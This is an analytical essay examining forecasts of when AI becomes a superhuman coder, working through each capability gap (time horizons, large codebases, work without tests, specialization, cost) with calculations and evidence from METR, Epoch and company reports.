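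The last column of the table is the combined share that people with the full tree gave to the missing causes and "All Other Problems". It is not based on records of real breakdowns, so the experiment shows that people's answers depend on which causes they see, but not whether either set of answers was accurate.

The experiment also differs from a forecast of AI progress because the students were dividing up a fixed total of 100 delays, so anything they left out of one category had to go into another. Gap sizes have no fixed total. If forecasters allow too little for unlisted difficulties, the other gaps need not grow to make up for it, and the superhuman coder arrives too early in the forecast. In a follow-up study closer to this situation, people who saw a short tree gave a car a lower overall chance of failing to start than people who saw the full tree did.

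How well the result applies to AI forecasts also depends on its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Availability could easily affect anyone who forecasts AI progress. Credibility should affect FutureSearch, which adopted a list from others, more than Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote part of the list themselves. Yet FutureSearch made by far the largest allowance for unlisted difficulties.

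Fischhoff and colleagues also found in 1978 that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two separate branches. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, similarly studied how judged probabilities depend on the way an analyst divides up the possibilities. Lifland and Jurkovic split the work of a software engineer into six named gaps. If splitting has a similar effect on estimates of time, their total for those six could be too high, even if their estimate for the seventh is too low.

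The experiments therefore give a reason to suspect that the estimate for the seventh gap is too low, but they can't be used to calculate a better one. Students and mechanics gave "All Other Problems" between about a third and a half of the consistent share. Correcting Lifland's median by the same factor would raise it from 5.5 months to between 11 and 18, still inside his 80% interval. But the psychologists could calculate that factor only because they had removed the causes themselves, whereas nobody knows what is missing from the list of gaps.

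## Long tasks and large codebases

The first two gaps after saturation concern how long a task takes and how much code it involves. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first of these, the time-horizon gap, to take longer to close than any other. It accounts for 42% of the sum of Lifland's medians and 49% of Jurkovic's, but only 17% of FutureSearch's.

### The time-horizon gap

The milestone for this gap is completing, with 80% reliability, month-long projects that change at most 10,000 lines of code in files totaling up to 20,000 lines. A month here means 160 hours of work, or four 40-hour weeks.

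Lifland and Jurkovic calculate the gap from the AI's 80% horizon at saturation, the horizon that the milestone requires, and the time each doubling takes. These are Lifland's figures, with the geometric mean of each interval as its midpoint:

| Input | 80% interval | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at saturation | 0.5 to 15 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Horizon required | 8 to 1,000 hours | 89 hours |
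| Doubling time | 0.5 to 18 months | 3 months |

The number of doublings between the two horizons is

log₂(89 / 2.7) ≈ 5

At three months each, five doublings take 15 months.

Lifland reached the starting horizon by guessing that an AI at saturation would succeed at about 60% of eight-hour tasks. Since METR's 80% horizons are about five times shorter than its 50% horizons, he guessed that going from 60% to 80% would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, to roughly 2.5 hours. METR's logistic curve gives a factor of 3.1 and a horizon of 2.6 hours, so his guess fits the data he was using.

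The required horizon is based on intuition. Lifland felt that two to four weeks was "about right" for the easier end of difficult coding projects. The midpoint of 89 hours is just over two working weeks, so a typical run of the simulation requires a horizon not much longer than half the month given in the milestone's description.

The doubling time has the weakest support. Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5 months for early 2025 was a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster pace since 2024. They then shortened it to three months for the period after saturation, partly because growth might have sped up by then. They also reasoned that METR's longer tasks get harder in ways the milestone doesn't require, such as giving poorer feedback, so an AI might meet the milestone before METR's trend reached the required length. They combined these adjustments by intuition. At 4.5 months each,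 the same five doublings would take almost 23 months. titotal objected that the allowance for faster growth shortens the doubling time in every simulation run, including those that are supposed to have steady growth.

### Why the published medians differ from 15 months

The published medians for this gap are 18 months for Lifland, 16 for Jurkovic and 12.7 for FutureSearch. Lifland's and Jurkovic's come from a simulation, so they may differ from the product of the midpoints. The simulation also allows the time per doubling to change. Lifland gives a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that it takes 10% more. Five doublings take about 12 months if they speed up this way and 18 if they slow down.

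These features could make the medians differ from 15 months, but they don't explain why the medians are higher. Lifland thinks a speed-up is much more likely than a slowdown, which should lower the median. Drawing the inputs at random also lowers it. With steady growth and independent draws from Lifland's intervals, the median is roughly 12 months, or 14 if the forecaster discards the runs in which AI has already met the milestone at saturation. Jurkovic's midpoints imply a slightly longer gap than Lifland's, but his published median is shorter.

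A required horizon of a full 160 hours would give Lifland almost exactly 18 months, but it would also give Jurkovic 18, so the written description doesn't fully account for either number. The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty, since Lifland's 80% interval runs from 2 to 144 months. Lifland also warned that the effects he measured on the medians of a later version of the model were not precise to within a month or two.

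The published tables don't include FutureSearch's inputs. This is the only gap for which FutureSearch's median is lower than the other forecasters', and its interval ends at 48 months, a third of Lifland's upper end. Schwarz says all the forecasters roughly agree on the time-horizon trend. FutureSearch's later date for the superhuman coder comes from its estimates for the remaining gaps.

### The engineering-complexity gap

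The next milestone has the same month-long tasks and tests but involves more code, with more than 20,000 lines changed in files that total more than 500,000 lines. Lifland and Jurkovic's median for this gap is 3 months. FutureSearch's is 11 months, with an interval of 2.4 to 33.9 months.

Lifland's reasoning uses lines of code as a measure of complexity. Saturating RE-Bench requires changes to about 250 lines in files of about 500. From a very rough analysis of METR's tasks, he and Jurkovic concluded that both numbers grow in proportion to the length of the task. A month of work is 20 times as long as eight hours, and on this basis they set the earlier milestone at 10,000 changed lines in files of 20,000. (Twenty times the RE-Bench figures would be 5,000 and 10,000, so that milestone is about twice as demanding as their reasoning implies.)

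The move to the second milestone doubles the number of changed lines and multiplies the size of the files by 25. Lifland then takes these steps:

1. He guesses that changed lines matter more than the size of the files, and treats the two increases together as a fourfold increase in code, or two doublings.
2. He allows three months for each doubling, the pace he expects for time horizons by then. This gives six months.
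3. He halves the result, because AI should learn to handle more code faster when nothing else about the tasks is getting harder.

The 25-fold increase in surrounding code gets very little weight in this calculation. The same steps would have produced about 4 months if Lifland had weighted both increases equally, and 7 months if he had counted only the size of the files. Both are well short of FutureSearch's 11 months, so the weighting can't explain its higher estimate.

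FutureSearch doubts that the trend applies at all. Schwarz argues that a 20,000-line change to a codebase of 500,000 lines differs in kind from a small change, and that it is too far from existing data to extrapolate with much confidence. AI companies might need a new way of training for it, using artificial examples of good changes of that size. FutureSearch allowed for a significant delay while companies learned to produce such examples. Its forecasters also pointed out that finding and fixing faults in a large program may be harder than writing a new one.

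Their written reasons don't quite match the published milestone. They discuss an increase from 10,000 lines to 100,000, and Lifland also mentions files of 100,000 lines when explaining a later gap. The milestone may have become harder after the forecasters wrote some of their reasoning. If so, FutureSearch might have estimated more than 11 months for the published version.

titotal found another inconsistency. Lifland uses a doubling time of three months for this gap, but three months is already his median at saturation, when the AI's horizon is only about 2.5 hours. titotal counted eight more doublings before the AI reaches the engineering-complexity gap. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doubling time should by then have fallen to 1.2 months.

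titotal's count of eight doublings is too high. Lifland's medians are five doublings apart, and even the milestone's full 160 hours is only about six doublings from the start. Eight doublings lead to a horizon of 640 to 700 hours, close to the number of hours in a calendar month, so titotal may have counted nights and weekends as work. After five doublings, the doubling time would be about 1.8 months.

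titotal is still right that the numbers conflict when growth accelerates, though they agree when it is steady. Correcting the conflict would reduce Lifland's estimate from 3 months to about 1.7, and the superhuman coder would arrive slightly earlier. A much larger problem is that both gaps depend on METR's trend. If the doubling time is wrong, Lifland's estimates for both will be wrong in the same direction.

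### Time horizons in late 2026

METR has revised its measurements twice since the forecast. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. The change of tasks affected the estimated doubling time for recent models:

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
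| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the larger set since 2019 uses the original estimates for the oldest models, which METR did not test again.

The second revision came in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results. Jurkovic was one of the researchers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

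If that week is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figures, it is about 40 times the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. That is just over five doublings in at most 21 months, or a little under four months each. Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5-month doubling time for this period was slightly too slow, but much closer than METR's long-run trend. At the current pace, AI would reach a 50% horizon of one working month in mid-2027, rather than in 2030 as METR originally extrapolated.

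The milestone requires 80% reliability, so it is further away. If 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, as originally found, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon would be about 7 to 10 hours. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would take another 11 to 13 months to reach Lifland's midpoint of 89 hours, and 14 to 17 months to reach 160 hours.

The wait could be longer, because the difference between the two horizons may have grown. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March, so the exact ratio is uncertain. If a ratio of 14 held for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon would be about three hours and the 89-hour mark would be a year and a half away. The milestone moves later still because it compares AI with top experts, who finish tasks faster than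 the people METR hired.

A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose almost steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than making the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

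The best models crossed this easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025. Some of the fast growth that Lifland and Jurkovic relied on may have come from the easy stretch, which was a reason to expect a slowdown. But horizons have since grown from one hour to about 40 hours at a similar pace. This makes it less likely that the fast doubling times of 2024 were temporary, although nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate for tasks that take between a week and a month.

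### The limits of the measurements

METR has the least data at the task lengths that matter for this gap. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The horizon estimates for individual models are also uncertain. On the larger set, Claude Opus 4.5 has an estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

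Only some of this uncertainty carries over to the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Including people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would shift the milestone by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would also affect the doubling time.

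Another weakness of the 80% horizon is that the data don't support a separate estimate of it, as one of the main researchers behind the time horizon explains in a post for METR. METR fits a single two-parameter curve to all of a model's results. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the curve flattens and the estimated 80% horizon can fall, even though the model is no worse at shorter tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80% partly to use METR's figures, so their milestone has the same problem.

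The same researcher warns against drawing conclusions from horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or a person who works entirely alone. METR had no tasks in which the AI deals with a human over several exchanges, so its data can't show which is correct.

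Figures from inside AI companies suggest the difference is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' records of their own research work with horizons extrapolated from METR's data and models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, as many as the whole time-horizon gap at Lifland's midpoints. But a forecaster who added five doublings here would count some difficulties twice, because the companies' work also includes vague goals and poor feedback, which the milestone excludes and a later gap covers.

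### Projects that take weeks

In early 2026, AI agents wrote a web browser and a C compiler, and adapted a very large game to run on another system. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, estimates that each project would take people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected from the agents' measured horizons. The post also predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed more than half the time at 24-hour tasks, and the November measurements support this prediction.

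Epoch AI has turned this kind of project into a benchmark. In *MirrorCode*, O'Connell (2026) reports that AI can rebuild an entire program from start to finish without access to the original source code.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a larger, private project. Heumann spent three months using AI agents to decompile a popular shooting game, which means reconstructing readable source code from the finished product. Several other people helped, and the aim was an accurate and complete copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the game was *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, and 83% of the functions, the small units that make up the program, now match the original exactly.

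This doesn't imply a time horizon of months. METR counts a task as long only if people couldn't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. Agents can reconstruct many functions separately and compare each with the original, so much of the project may consist of short tasks, even though the whole is enormous. Heumann's account is largely about how people organised the agents to do them.

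Companies have also used AI on codebases of the size that the engineering-complexity milestone describes. GitHub used its AI tool, Copilot, to move the software that runs Copilot's agents from one programming language to another. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the result at about 800,000 lines and lists it among several recent rewrites by large companies. The AI company Mistral used agents to move a much smaller program, a 40,000-line simulator of underground reservoirs, from Fortran to C++ for an energy company. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* explains that the simulator had no tests, so the team first built a system to check that the old and new versions produced the same numbers. People also reviewed the agents' work.

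These projects count against FutureSearch's view that very large changes would need a new kind of training. AI was contributing to changes of hundreds of thousands of lines well before it could reliably do month-long tasks. If size alone were a major obstacle, those changes should have come later. Lifland's estimate of 3 months for the second gap therefore looks more plausible than 11 months, at least for rewriting.

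In a rewrite, unlike other large changes, the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. An engineer who adds a feature has to understand how the existing code works and make the new code fit. AI agents seem to be weaker at this. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software vendor DesignVerse found that agents working on older systems without special management used a company's existing code less than 60% of the time. DesignVerse has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figure doesn't show how often the agents' code failed. But it supports FutureSearch's narrower point that working within a large program is a different skill from writing one of the same length.

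## Work without tests or clear instructions

The forecasters disagree most about the third gap, for working without feedback. In the earlier milestones, AI has clear instructions and a set of unit tests, small programs that each check whether one piece of the code does what it should. At the next milestone, AI must complete the same month-long projects in the same large codebases, still with 80% reliability and at a person's cost and speed, but with no tests provided and "only a vague high-level description" of what to build. It may write its own tests, but first it has to work out what the code should do.

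Lifland and Jurkovic published these estimates, in 2024-months. The last column is the geometric mean of each interval's two ends, which the simulation uses as the median:

| Forecaster | Published median | 80% interval | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6 | 0.8 to 45 | 6 |
| Jurkovic | 3 | 0.5 to 18 | 3 |
| FutureSearch | 18.3 | 1.7 to 58 | 9.9 |

This is FutureSearch's largest gap, about a quarter of the sum of its medians. Schwarz calls it "our biggest crux" and puts FutureSearch's estimate 14 months above the 4.5-month average of Lifland and Jurkovic. But FutureSearch's published median is nearly twice the geometric mean of its interval. If the simulation treated this gap like the others, it used the geometric mean, about 10 months, as FutureSearch's median, and the difference shrinks to about 5 months. In that case, the published medians exaggerate how much this disagreement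 affects the forecast.

### How a scoring program helps AI

AI does well on automatically scored tasks partly because it can try many things and keep whatever works. Suppose an AI succeeds at a task on one attempt in ten, and makes 16 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

Extra attempts only help if something can tell the good ones from the bad. A scoring program can do this. Without one, the AI has to choose for itself, and if it chooses at random, its chance of success falls back to 10%. The benefit of extra attempts is usually smaller than in this example, because an AI's attempts tend to fail for similar reasons.

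AI agents relied heavily on the scoring program when METR first ran RE-Bench. In Lifland and Jurkovic's report, FutureSearch's forecasters point out that agents in METR's paper called it 25.3 or 36.8 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. A substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the starting parameters until the score improved. The human experts checked their scores so much less often that they needed other ways to judge whether they were on the right track.

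The comparison explains why the forecasters include this gap, but it gives little support to FutureSearch's higher estimate, because FutureSearch expects AI to depend on the score about as much as people do by the time it has saturated RE-Bench and met the next two milestones.

Automatic scoring can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. A fair comparison of automatic and human judgement has to allow for errors in both directions.

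### Lifland's three ranges

Lifland suspected that an AI able to do hard, month-long projects with feedback could move on to vaguer ones without much difficulty, because a long project already contains many small, vague tasks. However, AI had repeatedly improved faster than he expected on easily checked benchmarks, and these gains had made less practical difference than he expected. He worried that AI might keep improving by trying many things instead of by reasoning better.

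He turned these thoughts into a calculation with three steps:

1. Removing best of *k* and other feedback during the task adds 1 to 18 months.
2. This is only 5 to 50% of the way to tasks that are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplies by 2 to 10.
3. AI that can do massive coding projects will already have covered 50 to 90% of the distance, so he multiplies by the remaining 10 to 50%.

Lifland got the product, roughly 0.8 to 45 months, from OpenAI's o3-mini. That range seemed about right to him, and he used it as his interval.

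Anyone can check the result by treating the three ranges as 80% intervals of independent lognormal distributions. The median of the product is then the product of the medians:

√(1 × 18) × √(2 × 10) × √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 4.24 × 4.47 × 0.224 ≈ 4.2 months

The ends of the first range are a factor of 4.24 above and below its median, and the ends of the other two are a factor of 2.24 away. For independent lognormals, the logarithms of these factors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

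ln *F* = √((ln 4.24)² + (ln 2.24)² + (ln 2.24)²) ≈ 1.84

This makes *F* about 6.3. Dividing and multiplying the median of 4.2 months by 6.3 gives an interval of 0.7 to 27 months. The published median is 6 months, and the published interval extends to 45 months.

The difference seems to come from an error in the second step. If removing feedback covers only 5% of the distance, the whole distance is 20 times as long, not 10. With a range of 2 to 20, the same calculation gives a median of 6.0 months and an interval of 0.8 to 45, matching the published estimate exactly. So o3-mini very likely used the right multiplier, and the 10 is a mistake in the written explanation. The published estimate follows from Lifland's percentages, although multiplying the ranges as written would make it look too high.

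The percentages are guesses. Lifland also noted that all three ranges should refer to a harder RE-Bench, with long tasks and far more code. In early 2025, no such benchmark existed for measuring the effect of removing feedback.

### FutureSearch's case for a longer delay

Schwarz says that FutureSearch disagrees about the extent to which longer time horizons solve the problem. Lifland's third step accounts for how much of the distance AI has already covered by the time it meets the previous milestone. Without that step, his median would be about 27 months. At the midpoint of his range, AI has already covered 78% of the distance, which lowers the median to 6 months. If AI had covered only a third, the median would be 18 months, almost the same as FutureSearch's published figure. FutureSearch did not calculate its estimate this way, but this one judgement could explain most of the disagreement.

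Schwarz's main argument is about training. AI systems learn from people who rate their work, from models that imitate those people, or from automatic checks such as unit tests. If a software task takes a person six months, and researchers need about that long to produce an example of good work or to verify an AI's attempt, Schwarz finds it hard to imagine a company taking much less than six months to develop an AI that can do the task.

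The argument is reasonable for a single round of feedback, and three rounds in a row would take about 18 months. But several things could shorten the delay:

- A company can collect many examples at the same time, and can start long before AI meets the previous milestone.
- It can use old projects whose results it already knows.
- Checking a project often takes less time than doing it.
- This milestone involves projects of about one month. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the length to reach six months only by the end of the series.

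AI may also not need to train on full-length projects. Jurkovic thinks training on easily checked tasks could plausibly carry over to other tasks, in which case companies would need far fewer long examples. FutureSearch is more sceptical, though its forecasters accept that progress is more plausible because the milestone covers only coding for AI research.

If Schwarz is right about the cause of the delay, the simulation shortens it too much. The simulation reduces the calendar time for every gap once AI speeds up research, but the time people need to judge a long project does not shrink in the same way. A forecaster who accepted the argument would have to add part of the delay as months that faster AI research doesn't shorten, and would therefore predict a later arrival for the superhuman coder than the simulation does, even with FutureSearch's own numbers.

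### Messy tasks and the lag method

Jurkovic tried to measure the gap from existing data, using METR's messiness score. Kwa and colleagues created the score to see whether their time-horizon results would hold for less orderly work. They listed 16 features that make real tasks harder than typical benchmark tasks, such as an unfamiliar situation, a resource the AI can use up, or the need to coordinate in real time. A task gets one point for each feature it has. Their tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

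Kwa and colleagues also compared AI's success rates on messier and less messy tasks, and Jurkovic used their results to work out how far behind AI was on the messier ones. For a given success rate *s*,

lag = (date AI reached *s* on messier tasks) − (date AI reached *s* on less messy tasks)

He took *s* to be the best success rate so far on the messier tasks, and did this separately for short and long tasks:

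| Task length | Best result on messier tasks | First to beat it on less messy tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | About 60%: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | GPT-4, November 2023 version | 15 months |
| Over 1 hour | About 10%: o1, December 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7 months |

The method is useful because it estimates in months how long AI will take to improve, which a success rate alone can't do. Jurkovic thought the longer tasks were more representative of the work at this milestone, so the 7-month lag is the more relevant of the two, but it is also less certain. At a success rate of 10%, one or two extra successes could change which model came first, and the dates can only fall on model releases, which may be months apart.

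METR's messier tasks still have automatic scoring, so the lag leaves out some of the difficulty of working without it. The lag also includes difficulties that this milestone does not require, such as coordinating in real time. Lifland and Jurkovic did not have time to use messiness themselves, but they recommended that later forecasters consider using it instead of this milestone or alongside it.

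Jurkovic made a second estimate from RE-Bench. He guessed that best of *k* raised the score as much as 4 to 8 months of progress would, and that this covered about a third of the feedback gap, which would make the gap 12 to 24 months. He expected AI to have crossed about half of that gap by the time it could do very long tasks with millions of lines of code, which would leave 6 to 12 months.

His published median is only 3 months, below both of these figures and both measured lags. He describes it as mostly an intuitive guess. Part of the reason may be the shape of the distribution. Jurkovic wanted a low bottom for his interval, in case training on easily checked tasks carries over well, and in a lognormal distribution a lower bottom also pulls down the median. With the same top of 18 months and a bottom of 2 months instead of 0.5, his median would have been 6 months, the same as Lifland's.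 (Halving the 7-month lag would give 3.5 months, close to his figure, but he does not say that he did this.)

### The same code, judged by tests and by people

Having people judge the same work is a more direct way to measure how much automatic scoring overstates AI performance. METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this with 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An AI agent attempted each task, and METR scored the code twice, first with the original programmers' tests and then by reading it against a set of criteria.

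The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its code was ready to use. Much of the code worked as intended, but the problems included too few tests for the new code, poor formatting and low general quality. METR estimated that code that passed the tests still needed 20 to 30 minutes of human work on average. That is a modest amount, but without a person to do it, none of the code would have been usable. The sample was small, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

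METR (2026) followed this with a larger study of SWE-bench Verified. To change an open-source project, programmers submit a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. METR asked maintainers to judge pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written the code.

Because maintainers are sometimes inconsistent or unusually strict, METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's pull requests, its adjusted score would be 50%.

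Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. On average, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than on the tests.

A rejected pull request isn't always a serious failure. Human programmers usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it, whereas the models had no chance to do so. METR does not claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable code, and some might have done so after a round of comments. But the feedback milestone requires AI to work without much of this help, so the lower score is more relevant to the forecast. METR also concludes that forecasters should treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence, not as decisive.

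Both studies cover only part of the gap. They show how often AI fails to meet standards that the tests don't check, such as writing readable code that follows a project's conventions. The work of meeting these standards may help explain why experienced programmers took 20% longer with AI tools in an early-2025 trial that METR (2026) describes. But both studies gave the AI a description of a specific problem to solve, so neither tested whether it could start from a vague goal and decide what to build.

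### Epoch's trials of open-ended work

Epoch AI's trials of its own routine work come closer to that. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

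The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In a design task, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, but the model still produced a graph cluttered with information. No written rule prohibited this, but a designer would be expected to learn from the examples to avoid it.

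In the November round, Hong graded the work by hand and found that no model met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a forecaster who saw only the index would have expected similar scores. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters a lot for the feedback gap because an AI with no scoring program has to judge its own attempts, and making more of them won't help if it can't recognise the best one. By contrast with the models' reliance on first attempts, the early agents on RE-Bench checked their score dozens of times an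 hour. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if AI explores much more when it has a score to improve.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion but describes its findings as tentative, and AI as Normal Technology, which published it, plans to test more cases and newer models. Epoch's trials are also limited, because they involve few tasks, all from one organisation and most outside software engineering. The trials are good evidence that the gap still exists in late 2026, but they can't be used to estimate its size in months.

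### Whether the lag is shrinking

AI is clearly getting better at open-ended work, but it isn't clear that it is catching up with its own performance on tidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that AI improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks up to early 2025. If the time horizon on messier tasks is shorter by a constant factor *r*, and both horizons double every *D* months, then

lag = *D* × log₂ *r*

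With a fourfold difference and a doubling time of 7 months, the lag is 14 months. If the doubling time falls to 3.6 months, the current pace, the lag falls to about 7 months, even though AI is still four times worse at messier tasks. A shorter lag may therefore mean only that AI is improving faster at everything. The simulation already allows for faster progress, so a forecaster who also reduced the gap for this reason would count the same speed-up twice.

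METR's study with maintainers suggests that the difference between test scores and maintainers' judgments may have grown. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the models' scores based on maintainers' judgments rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than their scores based on tests. METR considers this result less reliable than the average difference of 24 points.

Jurkovic's method gives a rough lag for the same data. The best model of late 2025, released that November, passed the tests on 81% of SWE-bench Verified. If maintainers would have scored it 24 points lower, the average gap, its score by human judgement was about 57%. Test scores had passed that level between October 2024, when an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62%. The lag is therefore 9 to 13 months, within the range of 7 to 15 months that Jurkovic found for early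 2025. This estimate applies an average from several models to a single one, so it could be wrong by several months, but it doesn't suggest that the lag was shrinking.

Epoch's results for 2026 are harder to interpret. The top score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, which is fast progress if the two rounds are comparable. But OpenAI's best model scored 65% in both, and models were also improving quickly on well-defined tasks, so the gap between their performance on those tasks and on work without tests or clear instructions may not have changed much.

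Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal records suggests a larger gap. It shows a difference of about five doublings, which would take 18 months to close at the current pace, about the same as FutureSearch's published median. But some of that difference comes from later gaps, so the part due to missing feedback should be smaller.

All these lags are for AI that has not yet met the earlier milestones, and the forecasters expect some of the difference to disappear by the time it does. If the lag is about 10 months and half of it disappears, 5 months remain, close to Lifland's median. If almost none of it disappears, the gap is close to the 10 months that the simulation probably used for FutureSearch. The models in Epoch's trials give some support to the longer estimate. GPT-6 Astra can finish well-defined tasks that take people about a week, yet it mistook a fault in its own experiment for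 a finding. Judgement has not so far become reliable as time horizons have grown. Jurkovic's estimate of 3 months therefore looks too short, though it starts from month-long projects, which AI has yet to reach.

Better data would require tasks that are hard to grade, and these take a lot of human effort because someone has to judge every attempt. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that METR's main task collection contains too few of them and may therefore overestimate what AI can do on long projects. It proposes collecting such tasks from ordinary software work. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the code and a rough note of what the job should achieve. Afterwards, an AI model uses the finished work to write a precise specification and criteria for judging other attempts. The engineer can check these quickly, having just done the job.

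Researchers could also use tasks like these to test the feedback gap directly. They could give an AI the same job twice, first with only the rough note and then with the full specification and tests. Repeating this with each new model would show how many months pass between the first success with the specification and tests and the first success with the note alone.

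## Working inside a company, cheaply and at speed

An AI that has met the feedback milestone can complete a month-long coding project from a vague description. To do the coding at a leading AI company, it must also handle several connected projects, work on that company's own code, and become cheap and fast enough to run in large numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic treat each of these as a separate gap, with these medians and 80% intervals in 2024-months:

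| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialization | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |

The first two gaps are the smallest in the forecast, together making up only 5 to 7% of the sum of each forecaster's medians. Even FutureSearch, which usually expects longer delays, allows less than five months for both.

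### Why the first two gaps are so small

A typical set of connected projects includes one program that trains large models, another that runs experiments and a third that analyses the results. FutureSearch's forecasters agree with Lifland that the earlier milestones cover most of the skills needed to work across them. They add that an AI able to work without tests should also be able to handle complicated connections between projects.

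Jurkovic argues that extra training on a company's internal tasks is not difficult, and that the main limit is the model's general ability. He also expects agents to be especially good at AI research, so the company's projects should not differ much from what they already do well. Lifland says only that the specialization gap feels a little harder than the previous one.

Jurkovic's argument applies better to an AI company than to most other employers, because an AI company owns the model and can train it on its own code and records. A bank or hospital usually rents its model, so a forecast for work there would probably need larger figures than these.

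### A decision that nobody wrote down

An agent might be asked to speed up a company's training program that processes data in small batches, when larger ones would be faster. An engineer may have chosen small batches a year earlier, after larger ones made several training runs fail on their fourth day. An agent that doesn't know this could switch to larger batches, pass every short test and cause an expensive failure later.

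If the engineer explained the choice in the code, an agent that can handle 500,000 lines should find the explanation. If the explanation is in an old chat, the agent needs permission to read it, which the company can grant quickly, and the judgement to look there. If only the engineer remembers, the agent has to suspect that the small batches had a purpose, find the right person and ask. The earlier gaps therefore already cover the skill of finding things out, but not the information itself.

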